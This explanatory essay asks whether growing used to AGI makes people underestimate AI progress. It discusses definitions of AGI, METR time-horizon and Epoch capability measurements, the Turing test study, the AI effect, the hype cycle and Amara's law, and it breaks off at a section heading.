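# Does getting used to AGI make people underestimate AI progress?

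## What normalisation and underestimation mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, unlike software that can only play chess or transcribe speech. During 2025 and 2026, the term spread into contracts, product launches and ordinary news coverage, while systems such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude became everyday tools. Some people worry that anyone who gets used to AI stops noticing how capable it is and how fast it improves. Others think familiarity helps by correcting inflated first ideas about AI. A third view is that people misjudge AI mainly because of which systems and tasks they happen to know. Telling these views apart requires clear definitions, since "AGI", "normal" and "underestimate" each have several meanings.

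### A word without a threshold

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term AGI in 1997. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, it came to mean a system that could understand, learn and act across many domains with the flexibility of a human mind. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in more economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, describes AGI as AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers.

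The same machine can easily count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another. Software that did most paid office work but could not learn an unfamiliar skill would count as AGI for an employer of remote staff, but not for Gubrud's successors, who required flexibility. It might also fall short of the definition in OpenAI's charter, depending on how much economically valuable work is physical.

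None of the definitions includes a numerical threshold or an agreed test, which has already caused a practical problem. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend partly on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and under an agreement of October 2025 an expert panel must verify any such claim. Scientific American questions how the panel will decide. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Goldstuck recounts in *AI is now superior to humans* that when they pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman thought that Astra qualified but left readers to decide for themselves.

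In 2025 Ethan Mollick, an academic and AI commentator, called OpenAI's o3 model a "jagged AGI", meaning superhuman at some things and poor at others. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that in November 2026 Mollick described Anthropic's far stronger Claude Fable 5.2 as either a "jagged AGI" or "almost" AGI. Because the label has no set threshold, there is no date before which it was wrong, and people can use the word for years, tire of it and treat it as ordinary while still disagreeing about whether AGI exists.

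### The word, the tools and the risk

Normalisation is the process by which AGI comes to seem ordinary. People can get used to the word, the tools and the risk at different speeds.

Normalisation has probably gone furthest with the tools. From 1950 the best-known standard for machine intelligence was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with an unseen human and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it decisively in 2025, and Scientific American notes that this barely made the news. One reason may be the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting a task as intelligent once a machine can do it. Another possible reason is that many users have no task on which the newest model would look different. Zvi thinks that for "a thousand household uses" Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. The difference appears on long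 and difficult jobs.

Risk can also become routine. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it could help someone do dangerous biological work. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, graders estimated that the work teams submitted would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next danger threshold. Zvi agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and summed up the results with "The frog continues to boil". So a calm response to one increase in risk can be correct, but a series of such responses can still lead people to accept a level of risk they would once have objected to.

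### Level, rate and use

Underestimation means a belief below the measured truth, and there are at least three truths to fall below.

*Level* is what AI can do now. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, includes a December 2026 finding that US adults correctly identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was only 54%, which is close to guessing. Anyone who still trusts their eye to catch a generated picture is underestimating the level. Epoch didn't measure how confident people were, so the figures don't show how many make this mistake.

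*Rate* is how fast AI improves. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, admits forecasting too little progress for 2026. The researcher no longer found it plausible that, by the end of the year, AI agents would still fail half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. The researcher measures AI for a living and knew its current level about as well as anybody, so the mistake was about the rate.

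*Use* is what people and firms do with AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median OpenAI researcher's daily consumption of AI agents at $2,400 in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% from September. For the heaviest tenth of users, it was at least $23,000. Someone who pictures AI at work as an occasional question typed into a chat window would be wrong about OpenAI, but they might be right about their own workplace, since an AI company with its own models is very unrepresentative.

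### Unimpressed, unworried and wrong

Someone who is unimpressed by AI hasn't necessarily underestimated it, though people often assume so. They may just find that a system falls short of what they hoped for or have use for. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, shares the top place on one of the main capability indices, but Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that user feedback was mostly negative. Users complained that Astra solves extremely hard problems and then fails to work out what they wanted. They could be right. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

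People who are unworried expect things to turn out acceptably, which is a judgement about consequences. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown. Huang sells the chips that AI systems run on, so it would be odd to conclude from his opposition that he thinks the systems are weak.

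Conversely, people can be worried about AI and still underestimate its progress. In November 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, and estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. METR exists largely because of concern about dangerous AI. Yet according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

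Only "wrong" involves a comparison between a belief and a measurement, so a poll about excitement or concern can't establish underestimation by itself.

### The two claims

The idea that getting used to AGI makes people underestimate AI contains two separate claims:

- Familiarity lowers people's estimates. More exactly, a person's estimate is lower than it would have been with less exposure.
- The lowered estimates fall below the truth.

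OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026, and 46% in October. To illustrate the difference between normalisation and underestimation, we can imagine three people who guess this figure in both months, and assume that any fall in their guesses comes from growing used to the tools.

| | Guess in March | Guess in October | What happened |
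|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate | 23% | 46% | |
| Enthusiast who learns | 80% | 46% | Estimate fell to the truth: first claim only |
| Enthusiast who sours | 80% | 25% | Estimate fell past the truth: both claims |
| Person who never updates | 30% | 30% | Estimate too low by October, but it never fell |

Falling excitement does not by itself show that someone underestimates AI progress, because an enthusiast may become less excited as they learn more. Underestimation can also have a cause other than familiarity. If someone never updates their view, it can be too optimistic in March and too pessimistic by October. They may look like someone dulled by familiarity when their information is just out of date.

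The claim also depends on familiarity with the tools causing people to lower their estimates of AI progress. Estimates can fall for other reasons, such as a bad product launch or a change in the news. Showing that familiarity caused a fall would require a study comparing people who differ in their exposure to the tools and in little else.

### What to compare the estimates with

Testing the second claim requires a measure of actual progress. The oldest kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score near the maximum, because it can no longer register improvement. Someone who follows only a saturated benchmark sees scores level off and could easily mistake that for the end of progress.

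ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system learns to deal with unfamiliar environments, shows how hard it can be to interpret scores near the top of a scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard procedure and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, holds that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, as Goldstuck reports. On other tests, models still score well below the maximum. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%. By November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

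METR's time horizon is an attempt to put old and new models on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs each AI model on the same tasks, and then fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. In symbols, roughly,

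P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, β sets how steeply success drops off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works unattended for two hours; it usually finishes much sooner than a person. Nor does it mean a coin flip on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

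*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal takes these figures second-hand from The Information's coverage of METR's update of 20 November, so the exact values deserve some caution. If they are right, the horizon now grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

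The longest time horizon estimates are not very reliable. In spring 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit on its ability. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at that time. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that results also depend increasingly on choices in the analysis as the suite saturates. Correcting one mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

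The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

This uncertainty affects what can count as underestimation. Someone who guessed in April 2026 that the best model could handle six-hour tasks would have been at half of METR's central estimate but still inside its interval, so nobody could have shown that they were wrong. A guess of half an hour would have been too low, because it was below the whole interval.

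Beliefs about the rate are easier to check. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger professionals did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

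The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the other general measure. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines nearly 40 benchmarks and estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Overlapping results link the easy old tests to the hard new ones. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

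GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5 when Epoch AI's series of record-holders ended in the summer of 2026, and the record had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at that rate. The index is good for comparing models and following a trend, but almost nobody outside the field thinks about AI in ECI points, so researchers have to translate between the index and people's beliefs before they can say that a member of the public is wrong.

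Both measures also rely on tasks with checkable answers. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and its November update included messier ones. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam goes furthest with this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than the famous charts do, and that the gap is widening.

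OpenAI's own figures give him some support. In October 2026 its agents succeeded on an estimated 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. The belief that AI fails at most jobs that would take a person a full working day is therefore correct by OpenAI's records, even though success on those tasks nearly tripled in seven months, but it is a serious underestimate by METR's chart. Anyone who says that people underestimate AI therefore has to specify the kind of work.

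Anyone who claims that people underestimate AI progress also has to specify which models they mean. METR's investigation at Anthropic found that scores on the company's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express attributes the acceleration to models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, though it could also understate it if AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders who compare their beliefs with METR's figure can't check it.

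## The view that habituation makes people underestimate AI

Most people judge AI by how it strikes them rather than by a capability index, and that impression is a poor guide if it fades with use. A writer at Scientific American asked a friend when AI would achieve humanlike intelligence, and the friend replied that it already had. He suggested that if people in 1995 could try today's systems, most would call their intelligence humanlike or even superhuman. The writer goes further, imagining that people in the 1990s "may well have armed the nukes" if shown a system that talks fluently about science, builds a website in seconds and drafts a usable will. People who encountered these abilities one at a time did not react with such alarm.

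This is a good thought experiment because two audiences judge the same machine. But it doesn't settle which audience is right, because the people of 1995 would see an astonishing demonstration and none of the failures that appear over a year of daily use.

### The AI effect

The complaint long predates chatbots. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied, "That's not thinking" (quoted in the technology blog Daring Fireball, 2016). She called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorbed AI programs once they worked, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Anyone who judged the field by what was still called AI would have seen mostly failures, even with a perfect memory.

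The field has also shifted its own definition of AI. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), textbooks define AI by the problems that seemed difficult but solvable when the books were written, so the meaning of the term changes as those problems are solved.

The best-known version of the complaint is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which people attribute to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In his *CV*, Tesler says that what he actually said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version is about which software gets called AI, while Tesler was talking about how people see themselves. He explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

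The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter cited Tesler's remark in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and has made a similar argument. According to Scientific American's summary, whenever machines reach an ability that once seemed uniquely human, people redefine "real intelligence" to exclude it and call it mechanical, to keep humanity special. A character in his dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* says that the idea of thinking machines upsets many people. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (AI Magazine, 1982) that most people would dismiss what a computer does as "merely a superficial imitation of human intelligence".

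These texts support the habituation view less than they seem to, because Tesler and Hofstadter are describing pride. People who want humanity to stay special have a motive to dismiss a machine as soon as they see it, whereas habituated people are amazed at first and lose that amazement later. Tesler's explanation doesn't depend on repeated exposure, so it also covers animals.

Some older accounts suggest that familiarity makes people more willing to credit machines with thought. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in fifty years the general public would have no qualms about describing computers as thinking, as The New Atlantis recounts. McCorduck later wrote, in a short essay for the website Edge, that the question of whether machines could think was hotly debated for three decades "until the answer was, Of course". By then, she wrote, the intellectuals who took their identity from their intelligence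 had grown too old to press the point, and machines were all around them. This is one historian's impression, and it doesn't apply to everyone. According to the introduction to McCorduck's *AI Is Already Here, For Good Or Bad* (2020), people have assimilated AI in their phones and robot vacuum cleaners, but many still find the idea of a non-human intelligence deeply disturbing.

### How getting used to AI could lower an estimate

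The habituation argument proper has five steps:

1. People compare a new system with the ones they used recently.
2. Each gain soon becomes part of what they expect.
3. A system that does what they expect doesn't impress them much.
4. They take how impressed they are as a measure of how capable the system is.
5. Capability keeps rising while the feeling fades, so their estimates fall behind.

As a toy example with invented units, suppose AI's capability starts at 100 and rises by 10 a year. A newcomer's expectations start at zero and each year close half the gap to what the system could do. Surprise is the difference between capability and expectation.

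| Year | Capability | Expectation | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 140 | 115 | 25 |

Surprise drops quickly and would eventually settle at 20, which is the yearly gain divided by the share of the gap that expectations close each year. Someone who treats their surprise as a measure of capability will think AI has become less capable, and someone who treats it as a measure of speed will think progress is slowing, although the pace never changed. This would fit a person who found their first chatbot astonishing and every model since a modest improvement.

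But the same table also supports an argument against the view. The newcomer's expectations started 100 points below the truth and ended 25 points below it, so a newcomer who judged AI by these expectations would have become more accurate as they got used to it. The view therefore depends on people judging what AI can do by how surprised they feel, rather than by what they have come to expect.

The example also suggests that habituation shouldn't hide a large acceleration for long. If the yearly gain doubled to 20, surprise would climb towards 40, and even a thoroughly habituated person would feel that something had changed. Real people may well adapt less smoothly, and experiments are needed to find out how well they notice gradual change.

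There are many anecdotes for the early steps. According to Communications of the ACM, writing a program that played chess "badly but correctly" was once an accomplishment. The Turing test is a much better case because there is a careful experiment as well as anecdotes.

### What happened when a machine passed the Turing test

For a long time, programs failed the Turing test badly. A reporter for American Heritage who tested the entrants in one early contest always knew after a couple of questions whether a person or a program was answering. Asked about declawing cats, one program replied that guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers.

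Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested four systems on 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each round, an interrogator talked with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked which one was human. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analyzed 1,023 rounds.

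Some models received a "persona", instructions on what kind of person to play. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. If they couldn't tell the difference, the figure would be about 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
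| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine, and mostly they could. But when the machine was GPT-4.5, interrogators picked it over the actual human almost three times out of four.

The result has clear limits. GPT-4.5 passed reliably only when prompted to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old who didn't know much about the world, which meant hiding much of its own knowledge. The interrogators were laypeople, and a typical game had only eight messages. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and isn't a direct test of intelligence.

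Scientific American blames shifting goalposts for the muted reaction to GPT-4.5's pass. That may be true of some people, but others may not have been surprised because they already believed that a machine could pass for a person. Jones and Bergen had found that people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time in an easier version of the test, where the interrogator talks to only one witness. Millions of people had also been chatting with such systems for more than two years. The muted reaction therefore doesn't mean that people underestimate AI, since we'd expect the same reaction from people who had recognized its progress long before.

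Others had never accepted the Turing test. Jones and Bergen trace the objection that human judges are too easy to fool back to 1964, so critics who already held that view had no reason to change their minds in 2025.

The most useful evidence on habituation is the reasons interrogators gave for their choices. Many who took ELIZA for the human did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. This supports the claim that people compare a system with recent ones, since their idea of a machine in 2025 was evidently a polite chatbot. Interrogators also did well when they treated ignorance as a sign of being human, reasoning that any AI would have known the answer. They were so used to knowledgeable machines that knowledge made them suspicious instead of impressing them, but their estimate of what machines know was still high.

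Jones and Bergen also asked participants how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither had a consistent effect on accuracy across the two groups. We might expect frequent users to be easier to fool if daily use dulled their perception of AI, and harder to fool if it sharpened their perception. The analysis was exploratory and covered one narrow skill, so I wouldn't give it much weight, but it doesn't support the habituation view.

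### AGI "went whooshing by"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects the same reception for AGI. In 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, he said that a lot of people would have taken a system like GPT-4 for AGI ten years earlier, and that they now saw "a nice little chatbot or whatever". In 2024 he predicted that the AGI moment would come and go within five years and that society would change "surprisingly little", as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'* reports. His example was the Turing test: five years earlier people would have said that computers weren't going to pass it, then computers passed it, and life went on. (This was before Jones and Bergen published the result above, which suggests how many people already regarded the matter as settled.)

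By late 2025 Altman spoke of AGI's arrival as already past. "AGI kinda went whooshing by", he said on a podcast, and it "didn't change the world that much", though he expected it would in the long term. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him as proposing that everyone move on to superintelligence. He suggested defining that as a system that can do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as US president, head of a major company or the scientist in charge of a very large lab.

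Altman has a large commercial interest in these claims. OpenAI's valuation had passed $157 billion by the time of his 2024 prediction, and AGI is a term in its contract with Microsoft. "We built AGIs" makes OpenAI's product look good, and "it didn't change the world that much" reassures anyone thinking of regulating it. His proposal to talk about superintelligence also moves the goalposts, and his own company's progress is measured against them. Altman doesn't seem to mind goalposts moving, and told his 2023 audience that it was "great" because it made OpenAI work harder.

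He may still be right about the muted reaction, but his claim is mainly about consequences. Firms and institutions can take years to adopt a technology, so someone who sees few changes in society may be reporting accurately.

### Unimpressed and accurate

Altman himself gives the best counterexample to inferring AI's capability from how people feel about it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that AI would ever write a ten-out-of-ten poem. Altman replied, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care." He granted that Cowen would care about the technical achievement, but said that readers of poetry care that a person wrote the poem. He compared this to chess, where he said the greatest players don't much care that AI is hugely better than they are and remain obsessed with beating their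 human opponents.

Step 4 is false as a general claim about people. Chess players are about as used to superhuman AI as anyone could be, and they know how strong it is. Pocket calculators don't impress people either, but everyone still expects them to be better than humans at arithmetic.

Habituation could still make people underestimate AI in some conditions. A chess player doesn't need to rely on a feeling to judge an engine, because they see it win every game. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has no comparable evidence about whether it could carry out a week of research. If asked, they may have no better evidence than that it hasn't amazed them lately. I suspect people most often infer capability from feeling when they never see the ability in use, and mostly stop once they have a result to look at.

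The AI effect could also lower people's estimates of AI even if their surprise didn't fade. Minsky's contemporaries went from describing "superficial imitation" to predicting that computers would never really think. Saying that a system is only imitating doesn't make people less accurate if they just mean to withhold praise, but they may be badly wrong if they use the idea to predict what the system will fail at.

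### When moving the goalposts is learning

People accused of moving the goalposts are sometimes correcting a bad test. Chess is the usual example of the AI effect, but I think it's a poor one. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said the machine had relied on brute force, and people stopped treating chess as a proxy for thinking, which looks like changing the rules after losing.

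However, Bolter (1984) reported thirteen years before the Deep Blue match that AI programmers already considered chess "too mechanical and specialized". Computers of the time could beat any amateur. The programmers wanted a machine to do something "indisputably human", so they were writing programs to read stories and news reports and answer questions about them. At least some experts had therefore stopped seeing chess as a good test of AI well before Deep Blue won. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and complained about the AI effect himself, did not think Deep Blue was a good example of it.

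Someone who refused to move the goalposts after Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 would have greatly overestimated AI. If chess requires general intelligence, then Deep Blue had it, and people should have expected it to take over office work shortly afterwards. Chess turned out to need much less general intelligence than people had supposed, so the sensible response was to stop using it as a measure.

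Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment throughout the history of AI, and gives our limited understanding of intelligence as one reason for them. On that account, when a task is solved without producing general intelligence, we learn something about what the task required. *AI Evaluation* (2014) includes this idea in its description of the AI effect, in which some tasks stop counting as AI problems once somebody solves them "without full-fledged intelligence". *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) even calls moving the goalposts "an enabling and positive development", because AI succeeded in many applications by getting around the original technical challenges.

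*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) answers the brute-force complaint by arguing that the human brain is a product of brute force too, since evolution optimised it for the problems that matter to us. That seems right as a reply to anyone who dismisses a method for being inelegant. But it doesn't make Deep Blue good evidence for general intelligence, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

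### Telling a good reason from an excuse

In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 proposes telling the difference with a test from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Astronomers who believed that the Earth was the centre of the universe kept adding circles to the planets' orbits to fit observations that didn't match, and the additions predicted nothing new. Later astronomers noticed that Uranus was off course, worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and found Neptune there. Both groups changed their account when it failed, but the later astronomers risked being proved wrong by predicting where the planet would be.

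François Chollet's ARC tests are the essay's example of goalposts moving in the second way. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and published a test of it. OpenAI's o3 scored about 80% on that test in late 2024, and harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026, each aimed at specific abilities the models still lacked. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, tests abilities including exploration and planning. Leading models scored below 1% on it when the essay appeared, so nobody could say its designers had waited to see the result. Within months, GPT-6 Astra scored the 62.7% mentioned earlier.

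Stating the criterion in advance is a good rule, but it isn't sufficient. Even if every test is published before models can pass it, a series of tests can keep raising the standard indefinitely. The designers would also have to say beforehand what a pass would show.

Some criteria for machine thinking are old but still not useful. A critic in The American Scholar relies on Ada Lovelace's remark, from the 1840s, that a computing machine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The critic concludes that computers will keep performing feats that seem to show thinking, but that they aren't thinking. This position didn't change after Deep Blue, but no feat could ever count against it, so we can't use it to judge whether AI has improved.

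A standard that nearly all people fail is a strange one for humanlike intelligence, though it may be reasonable for superintelligence. Scientific American jokes that AGI now has to solve PhD-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market, "because, of course, that's what it means to be human". McCorduck makes the same point by noting that machines don't think like Einstein yet, but most people don't either.

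By these rules, the programmers of 1984 were justified in dropping chess as a test, since they gave their reason early and named something else that a machine might one day do, which was to answer questions about a story. Machines can now do that, so anyone who agreed that this ability was indisputably human, and who now calls it mere pattern-matching, needs a new reason for dismissing it. The same is true of anyone who considered the Turing test decisive until the spring of 2025.

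Someone can stop accepting the Turing test for no good reason and still know exactly how convincing GPT-4.5 is. To find out whether they underestimate it, we'd have to ask them how often a stranger would pick it as the human over a real person after five minutes of chat. An answer of 20% would be an underestimate, whatever they think the test measures.

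## The view that hype fades and estimates become more accurate

People who think less of AI than they did in 2023 may have overestimated it then. Many of their first ideas about its future came from people who were selling it. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was "probably a handful of years away", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected models that beat people at almost everything within two or three years. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collected these predictions and noted that the deadline is convenient because it is close enough to excite people, but most will have forgotten the promise by the time it falls due. Sellers of earlier technologies made similar promises. According to the Deccan Herald, promoters said radio would bring "perpetual peace on earth".

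On this view, marketing leads people to expect a machine that knows everything, but as they become familiar with it, they see it make mistakes. For example, Google's Super Bowl advertisement for Gemini originally included an AI answer that gave the wrong market share for Gouda cheese. After seeing enough mistakes like this, people lower their estimates until they match what the machine can do.

The argument assumes that people's initial estimates were too high and that people who lower them do so by about the right amount. The first assumption is plausible, although nobody can check Amodei's prediction before January 2028. The second is much less certain, and the best-known model of hype counts against it.

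### The hype cycle

In 1995 the consulting firm Gartner introduced a curve called the hype cycle. As Prospect's *escaping the tech hype cycle* explains, expectations of a new technology rise quickly to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and finally settle on a "plateau of productivity". In its 2024 edition, Gartner estimated that generative AI was entering the trough and would reach the plateau in two to five years.

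The curve's trough is lower than its plateau, so if a technology follows the whole curve, people at the bottom have overcorrected, like the disappointed enthusiast in the earlier table. Their low expectations are right only if the technology never recovers.

In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the full cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough don't recover. It based these estimates on Gartner's placements over the decades and further calculations. Together, the figures imply that only about half of technologies enter the trough. Cloud computing and solar power spread without a bust, while carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers went from boom to bust and haven't come back.

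If these estimates hold, people who become disillusioned with a technology are right slightly more often than not. But the data are weak. Ethan Mollick described them to The Economist as "vibe-based". *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) reports that a search of Gartner's databases for hype cycles produced results that didn't fit Gartner's reports.

Generative AI may not have had a trough either. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes a study by Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez, who looked at venture investment, new companies, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. Media attention fluctuated and traffic dipped in mid-2023, perhaps because of university holidays, but they found strong growth overall. However, these measures track interest, and someone can use ChatGPT every day and think poorly of it, so opinions could have soured while use grew.

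### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who ran the think tank Institute for the Future, said that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but Ridley writes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that it is unclear when Amara first said it. In 1965, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider had already called a similar saying "a modern maxim", in which the short run was one year and the long run was five or ten.

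Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law* (2026) attributes the first half of the law to friction. A product that works in the laboratory still has to fit a customer's procurement rules, old software and established routines. For example, VideaHealth sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists didn't mind the help, but they bought the product for its coloured overlays, which they could show to reluctant patients. The company learned this only by dealing with dentists.

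The second half comes from effects that accumulate. Music files became small enough to send over the internet in the 1990s, and the first results were piracy, lawsuits and falling revenue. An observer could reasonably have concluded that people had exaggerated the technology's importance. Over the next two decades, firms worked out licensing, payment and distribution, and streaming reorganised the industry.

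Both sides could be right at different times, as an example with invented units shows. Suppose a technology's effect starts at 1 and doubles every year, while people expect it to grow by 10 a year. In year 5, a disappointed observer drops that expectation and projects from the actual record by adding the latest yearly gain of 8.

| Year | Actual effect | Original expectation | Expectation revised in year 5 |
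|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | |
| 3 | 4 | 30 | |
| 5 | 16 | 50 | 16 |
| 6 | 32 | 60 | 24 |
| 7 | 64 | 70 | 32 |
| 8 | 128 | 80 | 40 |

The revised expectation is exactly right in year 5 and still the better estimate in year 6. From year 7 the original expectation is closer, even though it came from hype, because the observer learned the correct level but extrapolated the wrong growth rate. If growth had stopped in year 5, the revised expectation would have remained more accurate.

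The evidence for Amara's law is mostly stories like the one about music. The law doesn't specify when the short run ends, so disappointments and later successes both fit it. The stories also tend to be about technologies that succeeded. People who expected little of Web3, for example, haven't underestimated it so far. The law is about a technology's *effect*, which depends on use, so it doesn't predict whether people will underestimate what AI can do.

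### "AI as Normal Technology"

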